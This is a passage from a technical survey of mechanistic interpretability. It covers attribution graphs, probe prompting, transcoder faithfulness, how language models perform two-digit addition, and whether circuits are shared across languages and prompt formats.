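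An experienced researcher needs one to two hours to understand a graph by hand, so grouping the features automatically would make larger comparisons possible. Language models can describe each feature from passages on which it is active. But Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite earlier evidence that such descriptions can score about as well on a randomly initialised transformer as on a trained one. They therefore judge a label by the effect of intervening on the features given that label.

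Their method, probe prompting, works as follows:

1. Draw the attribution graph for one prompt.
2. Have a language model write four or five short variations on its concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. Record where each feature in the graph is active on these probes.
4. Assign each feature a role and a name by fixed rules, and merge features that share both.

The probes can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. One feature in the Dallas graph was active on "is", "the" and "as" across the probes, always just before "capital", so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)". It was most active on "is", which alone would suggest a detector for that word.

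Birardi and Paulo used Gemma-2-2B, whose graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features after selection. They used probe prompting to sort 458 of these into eight groups, including "Texas", "Dallas" and "Say (Austin)". An existing hand-made version had 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups carried 0.53 of the influence from input to output, compared with 0.30 for the hand-made groups, but they contained more than twenty times as many features.

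To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one entity and amplified the corresponding features for another, then checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Unlike in the Dallas experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention was free to respond. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layers. These were the success rates:

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
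|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The paper counts 44,596 interventions in all, while the conference abstract, Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596.

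With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states. The hand-made groups, which were available only for the Dallas side of the swap, did so for 38. Some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, were nearly impossible targets, probably because the model gives their capitals a low probability even before the swap.

These results extend the Dallas finding to a whole template, but the 72.8% measures how often someone can use the labels to steer the model, not how often the model uses the steps unaided. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried the features for the city, the state and the capital in all seven combinations, searched for a better strength when the default failed, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. They ran the same kind of search on the random features, so the gap between the columns is real. But amplifying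 only the features for the answer could succeed without involving the state, so not every success is evidence of a two-step route.

Random features also suppressed the original answer better than the labelled groups did in three of the four tasks. This is a reason to give little weight to experiments, on the Dallas prompt or elsewhere, that only make the right answer disappear.

### The same outputs by a different mechanism

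All of these graphs describe a transcoder, which could reproduce an MLP's outputs with a different computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies this possibility in a small network that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. The network uses two ReLU neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Transcoders trained on random lists recovered these neurons almost exactly.

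Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and produced all three 1s at once, although the original network processes this list like any other. The transcoder memorised the list because training penalises feature activity, and one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three.

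The feature and the original network give the same outputs on the memorised list but different outputs when the input changes slightly. Suppose the feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result, if positive, in all three places. On the memorised list it writes 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.5, the original network outputs 0.5, 1, 1, but the feature alone writes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. An attribution graph would also show each output depending on all three inputs, when in the original network each depends on only one.

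Training the transcoder to match both the network's outputs and its response to small input changes nearly eliminated the memorised feature. Olah presents this as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models. He also notes that a transcoder can stray only so far, because it has to predict the true activations again after every layer.

That limit is weaker for a CLT, whose early features can write the outputs of much later layers. In a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that CLTs can replace the steps with a sum of one-step connections, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does so because it grows with the length of all the vectors a feature writes, concatenated. Writing equally strongly to four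 layers instead of one only doubles that length, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

Ameisen and colleagues had seen a related effect on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a graph with a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the CLT graph left out this chain. For one example prompt, the average path length in the graph was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the separate transcoders. The shorter graphs are easier to read, but some of their brevity may come from the CLT rather than the model.

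The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful than the two-step path through "Texas". A CLT tends to merge steps that the model takes separately, and such merging would produce a direct edge like this one. The "Texas" step appears in the graph despite that tendency, and the swap to California confirmed it in the original model.

### Attention and inactive features

A graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For the Dallas prompt, it does not explain why the model's heads attended to the right words. In other cases, it omits the entire mechanism. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the important step, in which the model finds that word by looking for what followed "Aunt" before. On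 a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option but leaves out how the model identified that option as correct.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest filling this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. But with 235 active features per token, there could be around 55,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens at every head. Several heads may also contribute to the same result, so that no single head's score explains it. ACC++ already traces attention scores on single prompts, but not through the MLPs, which transcoders handle.

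Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, which is a problem when an answer depends on a feature having been switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a standard graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about a real person, Michael Jordan, and a made-up one, "Michael Batkin". A standard graph also omits backup components that stayed inactive. That is correct for explaining what caused this answer, but it means the graph can't be used to predict what the model would do if the main route failed.

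## Adding 36 and 59, and every other two-digit sum

There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so a researcher can run a model on all of them. To extend the Dallas explanation, by contrast, researchers had to choose which other cities and states to try. Ameisen and colleagues began with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Claude 3.5 Haiku gets every sum in this format right, and their 18-layer research model gets 98.6% right.

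### Approximate size and last digit

In Haiku's attribution graph for this prompt, features at the two numbers represent their last digits, their rough sizes and their exact values. From there, two main paths lead to the answer:

- **Size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path, of intermediate precision, refines this estimate.
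- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for adding such a pair, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

Each path raises the logits of the answers consistent with it. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95 and 85, at distances of 3 and 7, so 95 gets the most support from the two paths together. The graph has no separate step for carrying the 1, and none seems necessary, since the size estimate uses both full numbers.

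The features for pairs of digits are there because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. A feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so for any feature f

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a detector for "the sum is 5" adds a score for the first digit to a score for the second. It would have to be positive on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its outputs on those two inputs have the same total as its outputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same digits in the same positions. The detector would therefore also be positive on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. To avoid this, the model needs an intermediate step, which Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup table feature.

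Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features, as in the Dallas experiments. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the size. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then give 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it gave 91, and they warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the size features weakened the size path and left the last digit alone. So the two paths are separable on this prompt, though the wrong answers are harder to predict than the first result suggests.

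The Anthropic team also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the team drew a graph for the answer "95" in that conversation, they found the same features as for the "calc:" prompt. They suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add in a different way.

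### From one label to 10,000 sums

A feature that is active on 36 + 59 could be responding to many different properties of the sum:

| Possible label | Sums it covers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | 200 |
| The sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| The first number is in the thirties | 1,000 |
| The sum is between 87 and 97 | 1,023 |

An operand plot distinguishes these labels. It is a 100-by-100 grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other, and each cell shows how active the feature is at the "=" sign for that sum. A feature that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, one that responds to a single number produces a horizontal or vertical stripe, and one that responds to the last digits of both numbers produces a regular grid of dots.

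For prompts in this format, the plot shows the feature's activity on all 10,000 inputs, so anyone can check the label against it. Without the plots, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes. When they worked only from passages of text that activated a feature, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "the sum ends in 5" feature, because a 5 tended to follow. They also had trouble distinguishing rough size features of different widths. Most features in a language model have no operand plot, so similar mistakes in their labels would be harder to catch.

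A plot shows when a feature is active but not what it does. The suppression experiments above concern one sum, and Ameisen and colleagues used the transcoder's virtual weights to argue that the features connect in the same way for other sums.

### Sums without a plus sign

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that never mention addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is probably 45. It is also active in a financial table whose costs rise by a fixed amount from row to row.

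The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in academic references. One reference cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 is from 1995. The graph for this reference contains five recognisable addition features, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. When the Anthropic team replaced the lookup feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

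This swap is better evidence of reuse than the list of passages, because a feature can be active in a text without affecting the next word. But the team found these cases by looking at where the feature was active, so the cases, like the Dallas graph, don't show how often Haiku works this way.

A feature's effect on the output also depends on the context. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards "9". Other features, which indicate that the expression continues, help the model multiply the 9 by 3, and it answers 27. An operand plot made from plain additions wouldn't show that the features for 4 + 5 can also supply an intermediate result.

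### A bag of partial rules

Ameisen and colleagues took the idea of operand plots from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), who had used them on single neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic operations. Their main results are for Llama3-8B, with numbers up to 1,000, and they proceeded as follows:

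1. Use activation patching to find the heads and MLPs that matter for arithmetic. This circuit had an average faithfulness score of 0.96.
2. Within the later MLPs, keep the 200 neurons per layer with the largest effects, about 1.5% of the total. Do this separately for each operation.
3. Plot each neuron's activity over pairs of numbers, and list the recognisable patterns by eye.
4. Assign a neuron to a pattern if the prompts that activate it most overlap sufficiently with the prompts the pattern covers. The threshold was 0.6.

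They call the patterns heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Each heuristic is too vague to give an answer alone, but their effects on the logits add together. Suppose one heuristic adds 1 to the logits of the numbers from 90 to 99, and another adds 1 to those of all numbers ending in 5. Together they add 2 to the logit of 95 and at most 1 to any other.

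The procedure assigned 91% of the selected neurons to at least one heuristic, but this figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the labels explain. With a threshold of 0.6, a substantial part of a neuron's activity can also fall outside its rule. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns that people recognise.

To test the labels more directly, they first switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule. Accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers, initially 95%, fell by 29 percentage points on average, more than it fell on other prompts. They attribute the limited drop to neurons that don't respond to some of the prompts their rule covers, and to other rules that support the same answer.

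For each prompt, they then listed the rules that ought to apply to its numbers and switched off neurons belonging to those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. So labels based on neurons' activity over many sums can be used to predict which neurons will matter for a particular sum.

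### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) make a more general claim in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 two-digit sums and argue that all three use a form of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. They model the vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

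where C is a fitted matrix. The vector thus has one coordinate that grows with the number and four circles on which the number goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 out of 100 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
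| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits.

To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a vector for the right one. Patching in the real vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%.

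The procedure explains less of the model's behaviour than the representation does. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough for it to complete 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs, so the fitted version probably completes about 60% of the prompts. These experiments used only sums that GPT-J normally gets right.

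Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step in which the MLPs combine two helices into one, though they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities that define the Clock. Clock and Pizza differed in this step in the small networks, so finding a helix for the sum doesn't establish which way GPT-J computes it. The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well, although Llama is the most accurate of the three models, with 98.0% against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

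### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they may partly be describing the same neurons. A neuron whose input is cos(36° × (a + b − 5)) receives 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and less for the rest. If its threshold is 0.9, it fires only on sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label it with the rule "the sum ends in 5", and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a neuron that reads the circle with period 10.

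Ameisen and colleagues see a similar overlap. Their size and last-digit features resemble low-precision and high-precision versions of the Clock, and some of their operand plots look like those of the neurons fitted with waves. But Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which waves with these periods don't describe.

The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues don't show which account is right, because a neuron that fires on sums ending in 5 matters most for those sums under either one. A more telling experiment would shift the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 by one step and leave everything else unchanged. If one algorithm handles all the sums, the last digit should go up by one on every sum, so 36 + 59 should give 96. If the model relies on separate rules, some for particular ranges or digits, the shift should work on some sums and fail on others. An average over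 100 pairs of prompts could hide the failures, but there are only 10,000 sums, so an experimenter can check them all.

The answer may also differ between models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, and tries to connect them through a layer-by-layer account of LLaMA-3-8B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch, the way they split numbers into tokens determines whether circular representations appear. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, which produces circular representations. If the answer is a single token, as in the experiments on GPT-J, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still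 describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### Errors on particular sums

Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones, especially when two faults produce the same mistake on one sum and different results on another:

| Fault | 36 + 59 | 31 + 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten carry | 85 | 83 (correct) |
| Size estimate too low by about ten | 85 | 73 |
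| Wrong last digit | for example 98 | for example 88 |

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%, so most of its numerical errors kept the right last digit. Sums that require a carry, where the last digits add up to 10 or more, were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other numerical errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark had first suspected that GPT-J was forgetting to carry, which would produce answers that are 10 too low only on those sums. GPT-J gave over 400 answers that were 10 too low, enough for a strong connection with carrying to show up.

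They attribute the errors to the final step instead. GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high logits. The logits also tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common and why the model does worse on larger sums. These errors support the division into size and last digit, but they don't distinguish a helix from a set of rules, because a rule for sums ending in 5 would raise the logits of 85 and 105 as well as 95.

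Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. They expected fewer rules to apply to the incorrect ones, but on average more did. The rules' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on the incorrect prompts, so the researchers conclude that the rules are present but raise that logit too little. This is weak evidence for their account, because the model gives a wrong answer whenever that answer's logit is higher than the right one's, and the comparison leaves out the support for wrong answers.

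Carrying does seem to matter in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies language models that add three or more ten-digit numbers and write out the answer piece by piece, and it traces their errors to an imprecise internal estimate of the carry. If the three columns to the right of a digit add up to 998, nothing carries over, but if they add up to 1,002, a 1 does. A small error in the estimate near 1,000 can therefore change that digit by one. GPT-J's two-digit errors follow a different pattern, so an explanation of one-token answers should be tested again before it is applied to long sums.

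The explanation for long sums doesn't carry over to multiplication either. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems and found that the errors did not fit the pattern from addition. In small Qwen models, wrong digits at the right-hand end of the answer mostly had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. Further left, the errors were more often off by one, as a faulty carry would produce. Bolton and colleagues infer that the models track parity more reliably than the exact digit. This would fit a model that stores numbers on several circles, since the circle with period 2 could be right when the others are wrong. But the evidence comes from the models' answers, not their activations.

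## The same question in other wordings, formats and languages

The same feature for adding 6 and 9 helps Claude 3.5 Haiku with both plain sums and journal references, so a mechanism can work across topics. Translation is a harder test because it replaces nearly every token while keeping the meaning.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas prompt also drew attribution graphs for 'The opposite of "small" is' and its French and Chinese versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes all three with a word for "large". In each graph, features for smallness and features for antonyms lead to features that promote words for largeness, and all of these features are active on text in many languages. Other features indicate which language the text is in and help select the French or Chinese word.

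The amount of sharing depends on whether one counts all active features or only those that remain after pruning. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The team then replaced one group of features at a time:

| Part changed | Replacement | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "synonym" features for "antonym" features | a synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
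| Operand | heat features of "hot" for size features of "small" | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | features for another language | a word for "large" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also produced suitable French and Chinese words, which indiscriminate damage to the model would be unlikely to do. The synonym features were made six times as active as on an ordinary synonym prompt, and the answer switched at about four times in every language. This suggests that the later layers respond to these features about equally in all three languages. Because these activity levels are unnaturally high, the results may not show how much the features contribute on an ordinary prompt.

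The step from "antonym" to "large" is missing from the attribution graphs. The antonym features seem to work mainly by changing where attention heads attend, and the graphs hold attention fixed. The evidence for this central step of the shared algorithm therefore comes from the interventions.

To see whether the sharing goes beyond a few short prompts, the team had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions of a paragraph by the number active on either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for pairs of unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much more often shared between languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features than a smaller model did, and the difference between the models was especially large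 for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which have no alphabet in common. The comparison covers many texts, but it shows only which features are active, not whether they have the same effects in each language.

The multilingual "large" features still have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, so the team describes English as the default output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages also have nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific decoding in later layers.

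### Heads that serve several languages

Earlier comparisons used attention heads. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, translated the indirect object templates into Chinese and ran both versions on BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. For each head, they counted how often it made a large contribution to the residual stream. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions, and 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense. The second correlation suggests that a good part of the 0.72 comes from heads that make large contributions on almost any prompt.

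Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 Small with a Chinese-only model of the same architecture. Separately trained networks have no heads in common, so "the same circuit" here means heads with the same roles. The team found largely the same classes of heads in both models, but the Chinese model has no counterpart to GPT-2's Negative Name Movers. It instead has a copy suppression head that takes its information directly from the Duplicate Token heads. The team checked the heads with tests designed for the GPT-2 circuit, which may have made familiar roles easier to find.

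Chinese verbs don't change form for the past tense, so the verb task needs an extra step in English. In a small Qwen model, heads that copy the verb were important in both languages, while two heads that promote past-tense forms were mainly active in English. Removing the last few MLPs cut the share of English prompts on which the model's top prediction was the right verb from 58% to 18%. In Chinese, the share fell only from 25% to 24%. The Chinese result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was already wrong on three quarters of those prompts.

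Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B ("the executive has", "the executives have"). In both English and Spanish, the same head in layer 13 writes a signal for the subject's number along a single direction, and neurons in later MLPs read it. One of these neurons promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

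The signal lies along one direction in the head's output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences, then tested it on Spanish ones. Adding it to the head's output turned singular predictions into plural ones, subtracting it did the reverse, and the other top predictions mostly stayed the same. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than finding the same heads in both languages, because it shows that the Spanish computation uses the signal found in English. The circuits differed near the output, where one late MLP mattered more in Spanish. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish predictions only when the subject was plural. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that they tested one model family and two fairly similar languages.

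The largest comparison so far covers 29 languages and five model families. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, gave models prompts that ask for a verb's present tense and end with a pronoun, such as "I" or "she". They patched each head's output from a run with one pronoun into a run with another and measured the effect in two ways. *Target-logit recovery* is the rise in the logit of the right ending. *Minimal-pair recovery* is

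(Δ_patch − Δ_corr) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corr)

where Δ is the logit of the right ending minus the logit of the competing one, in the patched run, in the run with the wrong pronoun (corr) and in the run with the right pronoun (clean). Suppose patching a head raises the logit of the right ending from 4 to 5 and that of the wrong ending from 6 to 7 (invented numbers). Target-logit recovery is 1, but minimal-pair recovery is 0, because the head has done nothing to help the model choose between them.

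Gidi and colleagues mapped the scores of all the heads for each language, then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model. Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the maps were clearly similar, even between languages that aren't closely related. They were more similar when heads were scored by minimal-pair recovery than by target-logit recovery, so the heads that choose the verb ending are more alike across languages than the heads that make the right word more likely in any way.

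Languages without such endings, including Chinese, had much less similar maps. English fell in between, and its third-person singular, the only form with an ending, resembled the other languages more than its remaining forms did. Languages thus seem to share heads when they share the grammatical operation. But where the verb form never changes, swapping the pronoun may have little effect on any head, and a map of tiny effects would correlate poorly with any other map. The correlations also use absolute values, so a head that supports the right ending in one language and opposes it in another counts as a match.

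### Shared heads and different signals

Franco and colleagues repeated their prompt-by-prompt tracing of indirect object sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits used the same components across languages, but many of the signals reaching those components were specific to one language. When the researchers grouped the circuits by both components and signals, the circuits divided mainly by which of the two name orders the sentence used, and then by language within each order, with some mixing of Spanish and Portuguese.

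They also asked whether related languages have similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they averaged the distance between the circuits for matching prompts and compared it with published measures of how far apart the languages are in syntax and ancestry. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.88 in mGPT, and 0.80 and 0.84 in Gemma-2 2B.

These are high correlations, but four languages give only six pairs. There are 24 ways to match four languages to four sets of circuits, so even the best possible match would have at least a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random. English is the only one of the four that isn't a Romance language, so the correlation could mostly reflect the difference between English and the rest. Related languages also share spellings as well as grammar, and similar tokens might produce similar signals. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

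Whether a mechanism is the same in two languages therefore depends on what one compares. Comparing heads can overstate the similarity, because two circuits could use all the same heads while passing different signals through them. Counting common features can understate it, because the model may carry out the same step with different narrow features on two prompts. Ferrando and Costa-jussà avoided both problems by finding a direction on one set of prompts and testing it on another, although this test covers only the part of the computation that uses that direction.

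### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits made of the same kind of unit can also differ even when the model is doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to output D. The sequences had no meaning, so the researchers could change the tokens without changing the task. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appeared in the training data, and added a mixed condition. They then ran the search algorithm ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

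The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare words in a special way. Three further results point against this:

- The edges found only for one band also helped on the other bands.
- A core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.
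- Internal activations from one band could replace those from another.

Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization". They attribute it to the model having several routes that can do the same work. ACDC removes edges one by one, so small differences in the inputs can decide which route survives. This fits Rai and colleagues' finding that the overlap between two circuits poorly predicts whether one works on the other's prompts.

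To check whether their procedure could detect a difference when one existed, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for each rule, and the procedure detected the difference. It could still miss a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band if that advantage was less than about 0.013 to 0.026. The team didn't compare token positions or the features inside a component, so their negative result is compatible with the language-specific signals that Franco and colleagues found inside shared heads.

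The scoring method can hide these differences. Suppose a head feeds 50 later components and a circuit includes only one of those connections. Many studies keep all 50 when they test the circuit, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connection. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit tested at the source level may transfer to other wordings mainly because the test includes much of the rest of the model.

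Wu and Barez found that circuits for paraphrases of one prompt shared a small core of edges, while the other edges varied. A useful baseline for such comparisons is how much two circuits differ when the wording is the same. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this baseline for prompts that ask a model to grade a text. Circuits from paraphrased instructions overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same dataset did with each other. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields lowered the overlap noticeably.

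### One judgement in two formats

Feldhus and colleagues mainly investigated why a model's verdict changes with the format of the answer. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. For each of five datasets, the researchers used the position-aware method of Haklay and colleagues to find one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as "Yes" and "No". They call the part the two circuits share the Latent Evaluator and the remaining parts Task Formatters. For judgements of grammar in Gemma-3-12B, the circuits shared 3 of the 17 heads analysed, while 9 belonged only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the label circuit.

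Almost any two circuits in a model will have some parts in common, so the split needed a test. The team saved the shared components' activations from a prompt that leads to a top rating and copied them into a label prompt whose normal answer was negative. If these components carry the judgement in both formats, the answer should become positive. This table gives the percentage of answers that did:

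| Judgement | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Inference | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Sentiment | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Preference | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |

Six of these figures come from 26 pairs of prompts or fewer. The result in Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as clear as possible, but in 16 of the 24 combinations the copy changed fewer than half of the answers.

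Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the Task Formatters. On the inference task, for instance, they argue that the copied signal spreads over all three possible labels without making any one of them the top answer. They concede that a failure could also occur because the shared components' activity is itself specific to the format. In support of their explanation, changing the activations along one direction moved the output on the preference and sentiment tasks, where copying the whole pattern usually failed. This suggests that the two formats share a direction for the judgement, while the rest of the activity in the same components differs. Whether the mechanism counts as shared again depends on the unit compared, here a single direction or the whole activation pattern. The main claim, that the judgement is stable and the formatting fragile, is well supported for only one of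 the five models.

Smaller changes of format can also affect how reliably a mechanism works. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and varied the labels of the options. The models used a set of heads that attend to the option labels and copy one of them. Accuracy was higher with label sets for which these heads favoured one label more decisively, and the same heads showed this pattern on a second dataset. The evidence is correlational because the study did not intervene on the heads, but it illustrates how a model could use one mechanism for every label set and still get different scores.

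A user can also specify a task in different ways, by describing it or by giving examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using function vectors. A function vector summarizes what certain attention heads output when a prompt sets a task, and adding it to a run without instructions makes the model more likely to do the task. Vectors from instructions and from examples both worked, but they drew on different, partly overlapping sets of components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that the activations of certain shared heads had similar effects on bare prompts whichever style of prompt they came from. The findings are compatible because some heads can have the same effect for both styles while others are used for only one.

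### The same answer by a different route

Users usually judge consistency by asking a question in several ways and comparing the answers. A counting task gives an example of how this can mislead. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes five wordings of one counting instruction for Llama-3.2-3B, where the right answer was 10. The experimenters also read off an intermediate count by applying the model's final conversion into logits to the vector that enters layer 26, and taking the highest-scoring number:

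| Wording | Count entering layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

The model answers correctly with both the "how many" and "tally" wordings, but its intermediate count is right for only one of them. The original wording and "how many" agree at layer 26 but lead to different answers. So matching answers don't establish a common mechanism, and different answers may come from computations that were alike until late in the network.

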